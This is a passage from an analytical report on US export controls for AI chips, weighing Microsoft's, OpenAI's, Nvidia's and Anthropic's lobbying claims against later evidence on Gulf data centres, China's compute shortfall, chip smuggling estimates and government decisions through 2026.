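These figures are easy to misread. Fortune's *Microsoft to send Nvidia’s top AI chips to the UAE* (2025), an Associated Press story, gave the number of chips as more than 60,000, but one GB300 does the work of many A100s, so Microsoft was shipping far fewer. An A100 performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives it a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,992. If Microsoft calculated its equivalents in roughly this way, its two sets of licences come to:

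(21,500 + 60,400) × 4,992 ÷ 15,824 ≈ 26,000 H100s

#### Comparison with Microsoft's requests

In February 2025, Smith asked the government to abolish the caps on Tier 2 countries and keep the security standards. Microsoft's conduct in the Emirates closely fits that request. It accepted strict security conditions, and the government let it import chips without a fixed limit for the country.

But its Emirati business is a poor example of the harm that the AI Diffusion Rule would have done. The 26,000 H100s are only about half of the rule's country cap, and Microsoft could have avoided the cap altogether with a universal authorisation. The limit of 7 per cent of its computing power in any one Tier 2 country would probably not have stopped it either. Microsoft put its spending on data centres in the Emirates at $4.6 billion up to the end of 2025 and $5.5 billion from 2026 to 2029:

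$10.1 billion ÷ 7 years ≈ $1.4 billion a year

That is a quarter of the $5.6 billion the limit would have allowed on one year's spending. These figures suggest that the limits left Microsoft itself plenty of room in the country where it had perhaps its most important Tier 2 partner, though they do not refute Smith's argument about customers' confidence.

Microsoft had already met the security standards that Smith wanted to keep. By its own account, it was one of the few companies to obtain licences for the Emirates under Biden, thanks to "substantial work" on the conditions. A later competitor would have had to do that work from the beginning, so keeping the standards protected Microsoft's lead, though the company may well have believed in them too.

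Smith wanted Emirati companies to get their own chips. Semafor's *Microsoft says UAE AI chip approval ‘first step’ for Emirati access* reported that Microsoft saw its own licences as a first step towards this. Microsoft would have had little reason to encourage such access if it mainly wanted protection from local rivals, though G42 is a special case because Microsoft owns part of it.

### OpenAI's project in Abu Dhabi

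On 15 May 2025, two days after BIS announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, the American and Emirati presidents attended the unveiling of a planned five-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi. G42 would lead a consortium with American partners, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025). A week later, OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE* announced a one-gigawatt cluster there and said the first 200 megawatts should start running in 2026. OpenAI's partners on the cluster were G42, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank. The Emirates would also make ChatGPT available nationwide and invest in OpenAI's Stargate data centres in the United States.

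Electrical power can be turned into a rough number of chips. An H100 draws up to 700 watts. If the rest of the server, the network and the cooling double that, each chip needs 1.4 kilowatts:

200 megawatts ÷ 1.4 kilowatts ≈ 143,000 H100s

1 gigawatt ÷ 1.4 kilowatts ≈ 714,000 H100s

The first phase alone would have been almost three times the country cap of 50,000. Newer chips do more computation per watt, so the excess would have been even larger in the rule's units.

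The rule offered ways to exceed the cap, depending on who imported the chips. G42 could have sought a national authorisation, but that was limited to about 320,000 H100s per country in 2027, less than half of what a gigawatt can power. An American owner could have applied for a licence with a presumption of approval. Nobody knows how BIS would have treated an application of this size. The whole project was at least in serious doubt under the rule, unlike Microsoft's.

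#### Comparison with OpenAI's requests

The project is consistent with OpenAI's request in March to remove the caps. A project with five corporate partners and two governments takes longer than two weeks to arrange, so OpenAI was almost certainly negotiating it when Sam Altman told senators on 8 May that he supported rescinding the rule.

The deal matches OpenAI's other conditions less closely. In March OpenAI had proposed top-tier treatment for allies and for countries that committed to "democratic AI principles". Its first foreign partner, the United Arab Emirates, is a federation of hereditary monarchies. OpenAI described its programme as "rooted in democratic values", but the announcement mentions no commitment by the Emirates to such principles. It also doesn't mention a ban on Huawei equipment, which OpenAI had wanted the United States to seek around the world. The agreement between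 the governments may have covered either point. OpenAI could also argue that its March plan let countries outside the top tier buy chips under stricter security. Still, OpenAI seems to have given more weight to money, energy and Washington's approval than to the form of government when it chose a partner.

In November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements in Abu Dhabi on energy, investment and public services, and funds in the region were reportedly discussing joining a financing round of $20 billion to $30 billion (Lee, 2026, *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment*).

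The companies' arguments over theft and smuggling had missed the site's exposure to military attack. Iran attacked Gulf states in March 2026 and damaged two of Amazon's data centres in the Emirates, and a month later its armed forces named Stargate as a target. *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre* (Stan, 2026) cites a Reuters report, based on unnamed sources, that planners now wanted several smaller sites, some of them underground.

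### Anthropic's customers and investors

#### The ban on Chinese-owned companies

Anthropic already refused to serve customers in China. On 4 September 2025 it extended this ban to Chinese-controlled companies anywhere in the world, including those more than 50 per cent owned, directly or through other firms, by companies based in China. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) explains that Chinese law can force such companies to share data or help the intelligence services, wherever they operate. The ban also covers companies controlled from other countries where Anthropic does not offer its products.

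The October 2023 controls covered chip sales to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries, but no export rule required Anthropic to ban those subsidiaries from using its models. The ban is therefore better evidence of Anthropic's priorities than its requests for chip controls, which would have cost other companies money.

Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025) noted that an Anthropic executive had told the *Financial Times* what the ban would cost. TRT World's *US tech giant Anthropic bans China-controlled firms amid AI security concerns* (2025) put the possible effect on revenue in the hundreds of millions of dollars and called the ban the first public one of its kind by a major American AI company. Anthropic's own announcement gives no figure. The estimate deserves the same caution as Nvidia's estimates of its lost sales, since a company that gives up revenue on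 principle has some reason to overstate the amount.

Anthropic may have kept some of the revenue, because Chinese customers who evade its ban undetected still pay somebody for an Anthropic account. The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Reportedly Moves Tightens Rules After Chinese Firms Bypass Claude Ban* describes Chinese companies reaching Anthropic's models through services that relay their requests from overseas accounts. Anthropic tries to detect this, for instance by checking the time zones of users' computers.

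Anthropic openly said that the ban also had a commercial benefit. Chinese developers could use its models for distillation, which means training a new model on an existing model's answers, and then compete with American companies. The ban therefore protected Anthropic's product as well as American security. This benefit offset part of the ban's cost to Anthropic, but no one has published an estimate of how much.

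#### Money from the Gulf

Two months earlier, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had told staff in a message that the company would seek investment from the Gulf. The message leaked in July 2025. Amodei wrote that the Middle East had "easily $100B or more" of capital and that staying at the frontier would be much harder without it. Futurism's *So Much for Ethical AI* notes that Anthropic had turned down Saudi money the year before on national security grounds.

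In his memo to staff, Amodei acknowledged that the investments would probably enrich "dictators", and wrote that never letting a bad person benefit from the company's success was "a pretty difficult principle to run a business on". To keep investors from gaining leverage, he wanted a "narrowly scoped, purely financial investment", Benzinga reported. Kurko (2025), in *Anthropic Opens Door to Gulf Investment*, treated the memo as a reversal of Anthropic's ethical position. A message to staff is better evidence of a company's reasoning than a press release, though the head of a large company must expect such messages to leak.

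Accepting Gulf money does not contradict Anthropic's requests on exports, which were for limits on where chips go. An investor with a minority stake and no votes does not obtain any chips. The decision does conflict with the broader idea that authoritarian governments should not profit from powerful AI. It is also hard to reconcile with the reasoning for the September ban, which was that owners can put pressure on a company. Anthropic would presumably answer that a small shareholding does not give control. But investors without votes can still have influence, because a company that will need more money in a year or two has a reason to keep them content.

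The two decisions suggest that Anthropic would give up revenue to keep its models from Chinese companies, but would not give up its place at the frontier to avoid enriching Gulf governments. The sales to Chinese companies were worth hundreds of millions of dollars, while Gulf investment could provide many billions. Amodei also regarded China as the main rival in AI, and one could consider Chinese access to the models more dangerous than Emirati shareholdings in the company.

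MGX, an Abu Dhabi fund that already held a stake in Anthropic, took part in the company's $65 billion funding round in 2026. Semafor's *UAE ups pre-IPO stake in Anthropic* (2026) adds that G42 and the state fund Mubadala launched MGX, that the Emirates' national security adviser chairs it, and that it also owns part of OpenAI. Anthropic therefore has an investor whose co-founder, G42, needs American chips for the Abu Dhabi campus it is leading. If the investment influences Anthropic's policy, the most likely sign would be softer requests on Gulf data centres, though its position on China might not change.

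## Independent evidence on the disputed claims

Anthropic told the US government that chip controls were holding China back. Microsoft and Nvidia predicted that buyers who were refused US chips would turn to Chinese ones, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said he saw no evidence of smuggling. Few outsiders had measured any of this in early 2025. Independent researchers have since produced much better figures. Many of these figures come from one group, Epoch AI, so an error in its estimates of chip sales would distort several results.

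These studies mostly count computing power in H100-equivalents. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* explains the usual method, which is to divide a chip's peak 8-bit speed by the H100's. The measure ignores memory and software, so it tends to overstate the performance of Chinese chips, whose software is less mature.

### China's shortage of computing power

*What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) uses satellite images to estimate the size of Huawei's AI data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia. Cottier and Bye counted and measured the cooling units to work out how much heat the buildings can shed, and from that how much power the servers can draw. They then used estimates of Huawei's sales to judge which chips filled each building, allowing four months between sale and installation. They estimated that the site has about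 113,000 working Ascend chips, equivalent to 81,000 H100s. SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in the world, has about 14 times as much computing power.

Cooling equipment shows what a building could run, but the chips inside may be fewer or different. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) assumes that about 76 per cent of the racks are in use, the reported rate for the whole district. Cottier and Bye give a 90 per cent range of 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents, or roughly 3 to 12 per cent of Colossus 2, so even a large error would leave Horinger far smaller. The more serious limitation is that this compares only two sites. Two other Chinese data centres probably match or slightly exceed Horinger, and Chinese companies also rent computing power abroad.

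National totals are harder to estimate, but several published figures roughly agree. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) put smuggled chips at 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, which it described as about a third of China's computing power and 3 per cent of the world's. That implies about 2 million for China and 22 million for the world. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) wrote that the United States held almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI clusters in May 2025:

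0.75 × 22 million ÷ 2 million ≈ 8

Dan Wang, writing in Freedom Frequency's *America and China* in November 2026, put the American advantage at roughly seven times. These sources may share data, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Chinese owners also have reason to hide their clusters. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that its large dataset of clusters covered only 10 to 20 per cent of Chinese capacity.

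#### Controls or money

China might have less computing power simply because its companies have less to spend. Brookings lists both limited capital and export controls as constraints on Chinese AI developers. Alibaba plans to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years, or about $18 billion a year, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu combined.

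Black-market prices show that a lack of money does not fully explain the gap. Epoch AI notes that smuggled servers can sell in China for one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price. A company that pays this premium has money for servers it cannot buy legally, so the controls must be constraining at least some buyers. No study has established how much of the gap would disappear without the controls.

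Huawei's products are further evidence of a constraint. At 8-bit precision, its 2025 flagship, the Ascend 910C, has about 76 per cent of the H100's speed. Its 2026 flagship, the Ascend 950, has about half, according to Epoch AI's study of Huawei's plans. The 910C reportedly contained a lot of silicon from TSMC. For the 950, Huawei depends much more on the Chinese manufacturer SMIC, and it probably chose smaller pieces of silicon because fewer of them come out defective. This is evidence that controls on chip manufacturing work, but it is weak evidence about controls on finished chips, which the five companies mostly argued over.

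### How far Chinese models lag

Epoch AI combines many benchmark results into one index of model capability. By that index, Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. Wang estimates six to nine months. Stanford's 2026 AI Index found a gap of only 2.7 per cent between the best American and Chinese models, according to Caixin Global (2026). But a percentage gap on a test cannot be converted into months, and scores bunch together as models approach the top of a test.

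The lag is also hard to measure in months. The blogger scaling01 points out in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that developers release models at intervals and that two models seldom score the same. The measured lag therefore depends on whether one compares a Chinese model with the American model just above it, the one just below it, or a smooth line through all the American models.

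Seven months is less than the shortage of computing power would lead one to expect. Epoch's earlier estimate, which Anthropic cited to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), was that American developers increase their training computation fivefold a year. If a model's ability depended on computation alone, a developer with a seventh as much would lag by:

ln 7 ÷ ln 5 ≈ 1.2 years, or 14 to 15 months

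The measured lag is about half that. The calculation is crude, because a country's stock of chips is not the same as the size of its largest training run, and a Chinese developer may put a larger share of its chips into one model. But Chinese developers have probably also made up some of the difference in other ways. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) describes how they adapted with models that need less computation and software that gets more out of weaker chips. It also concludes that the controls raised the cost and uncertainty of AI development in China.

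Nobody can say how far China would lag behind the US without controls. Epoch's index of the gap between the two countries begins in 2023, after the first chip rule, so it can't be used to compare the gap before and after. The slower growth in Chinese training compute also began before that rule.

These figures contradict Anthropic's claim of March 2025 that controls had "effectively constrained" America's rivals from making significant advances. Chinese developers made significant advances and stayed within months of the frontier. There is good support for the weaker claim that controls have left China with much less computing power. This shortage may matter more than the lag suggests, because computing power determines how many people and companies can use a model.

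### Chinese chips inside China

*How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) estimates that Huawei will produce about 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. The longer study gives the figures behind this estimate.

| | Huawei | Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips, 2025 | 800,000 | 4.5 million |
| AI chips, 2026 | 1.5 million | 5.9 million |
| H100-equivalents, 2026 | 880,000 | 23 million |

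Epoch AI based the 2026 figure for Huawei on the supply of fast memory, which AI chips need and which is scarcer in China than the processors. It estimated how much of this memory Huawei could get from each source and how many chips that would support. The total matches a *Wall Street Journal* report of Huawei's expectations. The estimate is weakest on stockpiled and smuggled memory, which outsiders can only guess at and which Epoch counts as supporting 510,000 of the 1.5 million chips. With only Chinese-made fast memory, Huawei's output could stay at around 1 per cent of Nvidia's through the end of 2028.

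Chinese buyers are nevertheless using these chips to run popular models and are beginning to train new ones on them, according to Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape*. Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines that claim alongside leaked remarks by DeepSeek's founder about Huawei's systems.

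The prediction that Chinese companies would build and buy substitutes for chips they could not import was right about the direction of change, but US export restrictions are only part of the cause. After Washington lifted its restriction on the H20 in July 2025, the Chinese government restricted imports of the chip, as Epoch AI notes, so some Chinese companies bought Huawei's chips because Beijing wanted them to.

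The substitutes also fall well short of demand. The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American think tank that wants to keep the controls, calculated that exporting three million H200s (a newer version of the H100) would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. But CFR overstates the gap in arguing that even a hundredfold increase in production by 2027 would not bring Huawei to half of Nvidia's output. On Epoch's figures, a hundred times Huawei's 2026 output would be 88 million H100-equivalents, nearly four times what Nvidia is making.

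### Chinese chips in Tier 2 countries

Microsoft and Nvidia predicted in 2025 that limits on Tier 2 countries would send buyers in places like Poland and India to Chinese suppliers. BIS never enforced the country caps, so no buyer had to choose between waiting for American chips and ordering Chinese ones. Researchers can therefore study only whether China had the chips to sell.

Huawei had very few chips to export. Its entire output for 2026, 880,000 H100-equivalents, would fill the caps of fewer than 18 of the roughly 120 Tier 2 countries. If Huawei exported a tenth of that, those countries would share 88,000, less than two countries' caps. Shilov (2026) reports in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* that Huawei put its overseas AI chip sales on hold in September 2026 because it could not meet demand at home.

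That decision supports half of what Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told the Senate. Huawei did intend to sell abroad, as he had warned. But a Polish company that reached its country's cap would have struggled to buy many Ascends during the two or three years the caps were due to last. This was partly because other American controls, on chipmaking equipment and memory, kept Huawei's output low.

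Epoch expects Nvidia to have 73 times as much usable fast memory as Huawei in 2026, but 11 times as much in 2028. A cap that lasted into the 2030s would therefore give Huawei a better opening than the cap BIS had planned.

The United Arab Emirates is the closest thing to a real test, since the October 2023 controls required licences for chip exports there. It accepted American security conditions and, in 2025, announced a campus with Nvidia as a partner. But the country is very rich, has excellent access to Washington, and faced delay more than outright refusal, so this one case doesn't show what a poorer country with a fixed cap would have done.

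Supplying American chips also does not ensure that customers use American AI. Bresnick (2026), in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models*, argues that the infrastructure that secures the American lead in chips and cloud services also helps Chinese models spread. OpenAI and Microsoft wanted wide exports partly so that other countries would build on American technology. A data centre in Malaysia can run a downloadable Chinese model on Nvidia chips, so exporting hardware achieves only part of that aim.

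### How many chips smugglers moved

The Center for a New American Security in Washington (CNAS, 2025) estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of about 140,000. At the median, those chips would have made up 10 per cent of the computing power for training that China acquired that year.

The estimate extrapolates from known cases by multiplying a likely number of sellers by a likely number of chips for each. Epoch AI, which borrowed this part of the model, used 38 to 150 sellers for 2024 and 204 to 12,000 chips per seller. At mid-range values, 75 sellers with 1,600 chips each would have sold 120,000 chips. The ranges are wide because journalists could count sellers more easily than they could check how many chips each one sold.

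Epoch AI added a second method that starts from the other end of the trade. It collected indictments and press investigations about chips that disappeared from legitimate supply chains, discounted them for false allegations and failed attempts, and then scaled up for cases nobody had discovered. That last step matters most. Suppose that 130,000 H100-equivalents from the known cases really reached China. The total then depends on the share of smuggling that comes to light:

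130,000 ÷ 0.80 ≈ 160,000

130,000 ÷ 0.25 = 520,000

130,000 ÷ 0.10 = 1.3 million

Epoch's middle value of 25 per cent was influenced by detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, but chip smuggling may be easier or harder to detect than either. Epoch also gives two different figures for the upper end of its range, 80 per cent in the main text and 60 per cent in a note.

Epoch also compares its result with a projection by Aqib Zakaria, an analyst at ChinaTalk.

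| Estimate | Period | Median | 90 per cent range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 140,000 chips | 10,000 to several hundred thousand |
| Zakaria | 2024 and 2025 | 452,000 H100-equivalents | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | To the end of 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

The three agree fairly well, but Zakaria started from the CNAS figure and Epoch reused part of its model, so they are far from independent.

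#### What the prosecutions add

Two cases account for nearly 90% of the computing power in Epoch's list of alleged diversions, and neither is proven. In the larger one, US prosecutors charged three men tied to the server maker Supermicro, including a co-founder, over $2.5 billion of servers that allegedly passed through a front company in Southeast Asia. The indictment explicitly states that only $510 million worth reached China, though it also alleges that most of the servers ended up there. The Next Web (2026) reported that the co-founder pleaded not guilty and that a trial is set for November 2026. According to the charges, the men used heat guns to swap serial numbers and set out dummy servers to fool auditors. Gregory Allen told a House committee in 2025 about a similar trick, in which smugglers copied the serial numbers of servers already in China onto other machines before an inspection.

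The other large case concerns Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company. Bloomberg found that it had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, while Nvidia had catalogued about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The uncatalogued chips did not necessarily go to China, and Epoch's model allows for the possibility that none did. Federal investigators were examining the company by October 2025, according to BNN Bloomberg's *How Nvidia’s Jensen Huang got entangled in a China chip and spy* (2026).

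The evidence for smaller cases is firmer. One plea deal covers 1,776 H100s believed to have reached China. Prosecutors have continued to bring charges, and in October 2026 officers arrested the owner of Earthmade Computer, a California server business, over more than $300 million of servers that allegedly went to China through Malaysia and Singapore with false paperwork. *5G CATS* (2026), a technical proposal for tracking chips, notes that investigators in such cases work from shipping and payment records months or years after the event. The Earthmade servers allegedly contained gaming cards as well as H100s, so the exception for gaming cards, which Nvidia ignored when it attacked the AI Diffusion Rule, harmed security.

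#### Nvidia's denials

In May 2025 Huang said he saw no evidence that AI chips were being diverted into China, according to *Nvidia CEO sees no evidence of AI chip diversion into China* (Droulers, 2025). By then, reporters had already interviewed smugglers and Singapore had brought charges. Huang repeated the denial that November, according to a letter from the Senate Banking Committee. In March 2026 two senators asked the Commerce Secretary to investigate whether such remarks had misled officials who were deciding on Nvidia's licences, according to *US lawmakers ask whether Nvidia CEO’s smuggling remarks misled regulators* (Reuters, 2026). *The Jensen Huang and Nvidia controversy* (Betz, 2026) reported that Huang also faces questions from Congress about export controls after a controversy in which he resigned for 11 days.

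By June 2026 Huang was making a different argument, that smuggled systems cannot work at the scale modern AI demands because Nvidia will not support or repair them. The lack of support probably does cause problems, but Chinese buyers pay up to double for the equipment, which suggests they can use it.

#### What the estimates mean for the caps

Smuggling was larger than Anthropic's April 2025 examples suggested. Epoch estimates that Nvidia legally sold China H20s equivalent to about 220,000 H100s between 2024 and the April 2025 restriction. Its median estimate for chips smuggled through the end of 2025 is three times that.

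The evidence for limits on quantity has also improved. If Megaspeed's 136,000 chips were the mix of models that Epoch assumes for the missing chips, they were equivalent to about 300,000 H100s, six times the cap for one country. Even a company with a national authorisation could have had the equivalent of only 100,000 H100s in one country by the end of 2025. The AI Diffusion Rule would have made a purchase on that scale very difficult, although the licence requirement alone might have been enough to do so.

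### Whether caps would have kept data centres in America

Anthropic argued that without the rule, American companies would move so much computing abroad that the United States could depend on foreign data centres within three to five years. Testing this would require comparing investment with and without the caps, but companies never had to comply with the caps, so there is no data on investment under them. It is also too early to show that the forecast was wrong, because it runs to between 2028 and 2030.

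The remaining evidence comes from models and indirect signs. The Carnegie Endowment modelled data centre growth in several countries and found that American projects move faster than those in most other places, but it called the lead fragile. Any such model depends on guesses about which announced projects companies will finish. Carnegie's starting point is still useful because it puts the American share of computing power at almost three-quarters in the month the government abandoned the rule. If other countries had then tripled their computing power while America added none, the American share would still have been about half.

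Colossus 2 is also in Tennessee, so the largest site was still in the US after 18 months without caps. But OpenAI's one-gigawatt cluster in Abu Dhabi shows that at least some very large projects go abroad when the rules allow it. Two examples are too few to predict where later projects will be built.

Carnegie identified power grids, permits and political opposition as the tightening constraints on building in the United States. This casts doubt on Anthropic's assumption that a chip kept from a foreign buyer would go into an American data centre. If American sites are short of electricity, some of those chips would have waited in a warehouse or gone to a Tier 1 ally. But power shortages at home would also push companies towards the Gulf, making the move that Anthropic feared more likely.

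Customs records may provide better data. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* lists a database, updated in November 2026, that uses them to estimate where the world's AI chips are. The database could show whether computing power is moving abroad, but not how caps would have affected that movement. The security part of the argument does not depend on how many chips are abroad. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* warns that data centres may increasingly attract adversaries who want to harm a rival, as the Iranian attacks of March 2026 had already shown.

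### Scoring the claims

A claim counts as untested here if nobody ever faced the situation it describes.

| Claim | Made by | Score | Main qualification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controls have left China short of computing power | Anthropic | Supported | Nobody has separated their effect from that of money |
| Controls kept rivals from significant advances in AI | Anthropic | Contradicted | The lag without controls is unknown |
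| Refused buyers in China will turn to Chinese chips | Nvidia, Semiconductor Industry Association | Supported | Supply is short, and Beijing also restricted American chips |
| Capped buyers in Tier 2 will turn to Chinese chips | Microsoft, Nvidia | Untested | Huawei had too few chips to replace American ones by 2027 |
| There is no evidence of diversion to China | Nvidia | Contradicted | The largest cases are still allegations |
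| Smuggling through third countries is large enough to matter | Anthropic | Supported | Estimates differ more than fivefold |
| Caps would keep data centres in America | Anthropic | Untested | The forecast runs to 2028 at the earliest |

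## What the government did and how it compares with the requests

On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced that it would rescind the AI Diffusion Rule. Its main reason, quoted in Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026), was that the rule "would have stifled American innovation and saddled companies with burdensome new regulatory requirements". BIS also said the rule would have harmed relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. In January, Nvidia had warned of harm to innovation, and in February, Microsoft had objected to the second tier.

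The rescission gave Nvidia what it wanted, because Nvidia had opposed the whole rule. For Microsoft, it removed the caps but also the security standards the company had asked the government to keep. OpenAI had proposed three redrawn tiers in March and got none of them, though by May Sam Altman supported the rescission. Google had complained of unspecified burdens on cloud companies, so almost any repeal would have helped it. Anthropic had asked BIS two weeks earlier to tighten the rule and let it take effect on time, so it lost on nearly every point.

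Nvidia publicly welcomed the decision, and Jensen Huang told reporters in Taipei the following week that the assumptions behind the rule had been wrong. Altman and Microsoft's Brad Smith had already given their views to the Senate on 8 May. Google and Anthropic are not known to have reacted publicly to the announcement itself.

### The guidance on Huawei chips

BIS issued three pieces of guidance the same day. The guidance on Chinese chips came closest to a company's request, since OpenAI had asked in March for worldwide bans on Huawei chips. The law firm Reed Smith (2025) explains that BIS presumed Huawei's Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D were produced in violation of export controls, because Huawei had probably used American technology to design or make them without permission. American law forbids anyone to use, sell or service such goods without authorisation, so a data centre in Malaysia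 that installed Ascends could face American penalties.

BIS's first press release said that using these chips anywhere in the world broke US export controls. BIS soon replaced this with a milder warning about the risks, on 16 May according to Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* (2025). OpenAI had wanted foreign governments to ban the chips, but BIS threatened the users instead, which would deter a bank with a New York office much more than a local company with no American business.

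The other guidance dealt with smuggling and the use of chips to train AI for military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. BIS told exporters to watch for sudden jumps in orders and buyers at residential addresses, and to take special care with data centres of more than 10 megawatts. At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, the rough figure used earlier for Abu Dhabi, a 10-megawatt data centre could run about 7,000 H100s. The front companies that worried Anthropic would each have bought far fewer, just under 1,700.

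### Eighteen months without a formal repeal

In May 2025, BIS promised to publish a notice in the Federal Register rescinding the AI Diffusion Rule. It did so on 19 November 2026, as part of a new rule on another subject. Until then, the Diffusion Rule stayed in the regulations but was not enforced, which may be why Anthropic still listed it in a lobbying report months after the May 2025 announcement.

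Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026) notes that companies had been unsure whether parts of the rule that repeated older guidance still applied. BIS finally removed most of the rule, including the control on model weights. It kept the worldwide reach of American jurisdiction over foreign-made AI chips and an exception for chip manufacturing.

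### The H20 from April to August 2025

Anthropic had asked in March for controls on Nvidia's H20, and on 9 April, a month before the rescission, the government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the chip to China. Nvidia told investors that the requirement also covered any other chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth or connection speed. The bandwidth criterion closely fits Anthropic's argument that memory bandwidth made the H20 valuable, and it stopped Nvidia from offering a slightly slower chip with the same memory. The government gave a different reason, that the chips might end up in a Chinese supercomputer.

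Huang argued that the restriction would hand Huawei a market worth tens of billions of dollars, and he called the controls on China a failure. He wanted Chinese developers to keep building on American technology. On 14 July, a few days after Huang met President Trump, Nvidia announced the government had assured it of licences for the H20.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick defended the reversal with an argument much like Huang's. He said the United States should sell China enough chips to keep its developers dependent on American technology, while holding back the better ones. He also tied the decision to trade talks in which the US government wanted China to resume exports of rare-earth magnets.

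Anthropic objected nine days after Nvidia's announcement. It conceded that Huawei made chips with more raw computing power than the H20, but wrote that no Chinese chip matched the H20's memory bandwidth. It cited testimony by Lutnick and by BIS's head, Jeffrey Kessler, that Huawei was struggling to produce enough chips. Anthropic concluded that selling the H20 would make up for China's chip shortage without diverting the Chinese Communist Party from pursuing self-reliance.

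The prediction about self-reliance proved more accurate than the one about the shortage. Chinese authorities soon discouraged companies from buying the H20, and Nvidia sold only about $50 million worth in the quarter that ended in October 2025, compared with $4.6 billion in the quarter when the restriction began. So few H20s cannot have added much to China's computing power, and they did little to keep Chinese developers on American hardware, which was Huang's aim.

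In August, Nvidia agreed to give the government 15 per cent of its revenue from H20 sales to China. Trump said he had asked for 20 per cent and Huang had bargained him down. None of the five companies is known to have asked for such an arrangement. The arrangement is hard to defend on security grounds, because the payment does not reduce any security risk from China having the chips.

### The AI Action Plan and the March submissions

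The White House published its AI Action Plan, *Winning the Race*, on 23 July. On exports, the plan recommends selling American AI widely to friendly countries and enforcing controls more strictly against adversaries.

| Subject | What the companies asked for in March | What the plan recommends |
|---|---|---|
| Sales to friendly countries | OpenAI: win as many countries as possible; Google: let American companies export AI services | Packages of American chips, models and software for countries that join an American AI alliance |
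| Tiers and caps | OpenAI: redraw the tiers, remove the caps; Anthropic: keep both, add agreements with high-risk countries | Nothing on either |
| AI chips for China | Anthropic: control the H20; OpenAI: possibly control more chips | Deny adversaries advanced computing power; no chip named |
| Safeguards in chips | OpenAI: develop them | Explore using location checks |
| Enforcement | Anthropic and Google: more resources for BIS | More monitoring where diversion is likely, with help from intelligence agencies; no sum |
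| Chinese equipment | OpenAI: seek bans abroad | Keep adversaries' technology out of American AI infrastructure |
| Model weights | Anthropic: restrict some; OpenAI: balanced controls, "if any" | No new export control |

OpenAI's submission matches the plan best, particularly on spreading American technology and checking where chips are. But OpenAI made more requests than the other companies, so some matches were likely by chance. Others supported location checks too, including think tanks and the members of Congress behind the Chip Security Act, which Nvidia lobbied on.

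The plan also recommends placing new controls on the components of chipmaking equipment and pressing allies to adopt American controls. OpenAI had suggested controls on the components used to make AI chips, and the chip industry's association had wanted allies to adopt the same rules since its January 2024 comment. Microsoft's submission apparently gave little emphasis to exports, and Nvidia is not known to have made one, so neither company's requests can be compared with the plan in detail, but the plan's emphasis on exporting to allies suits both.

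Anthropic praised most of the plan and wrote that many of the recommendations reflected its March submission. It mainly cited faster permits for energy projects, wider use of AI by the government, and research on AI safety. It regretted that the plan did not do more to make AI developers report publicly on their safety testing.

On exports, Anthropic quoted the plan's sentence about denying adversaries computing power and strongly agreed with it, but pointed out that the government had just decided to let China buy the H20. The criticism was fair, because the plan set out a general principle, while the licensing decision of the same month determined what Nvidia could sell.

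### The GAIN AI Act

In the second half of 2025, Congress considered the GAIN AI Act, the bill to give American buyers priority in buying powerful AI chips. Nvidia opposed the bill, saying that the company never deprived American customers to serve others and that the bill would restrict competition to solve a problem that did not exist. Microsoft, Anthropic and Amazon's cloud business supported it. Google took no public position, and OpenAI is not known to have taken one.

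Microsoft's support for the bill is consistent with its opposition to caps on Tier 2 countries. It wanted to install chips in its own data centres in countries such as Poland and the United Arab Emirates, and the bill would have given it priority over Chinese buyers. Anthropic also stood to gain, since it rents computing power from Microsoft's competitors.

Nvidia's reply was convincing for the H20, which American companies did not want, but weaker for chips that both American and Chinese customers were trying to buy. Lawmakers left the Act out of the annual defence bill in December 2025, but BIS soon adopted part of the idea in its own rules.

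### The H200 and the January 2026 rule

On 8 December 2025, Trump said he would let Nvidia sell the H200 to approved customers in China, with the government taking 25 per cent of the proceeds. The H200 is an H100 with more and faster memory. Its total processing performance (TPP) is also 15,824, so it has nearly seven times the arithmetic power of the H20:

15,824 ÷ 2,368 ≈ 6.7

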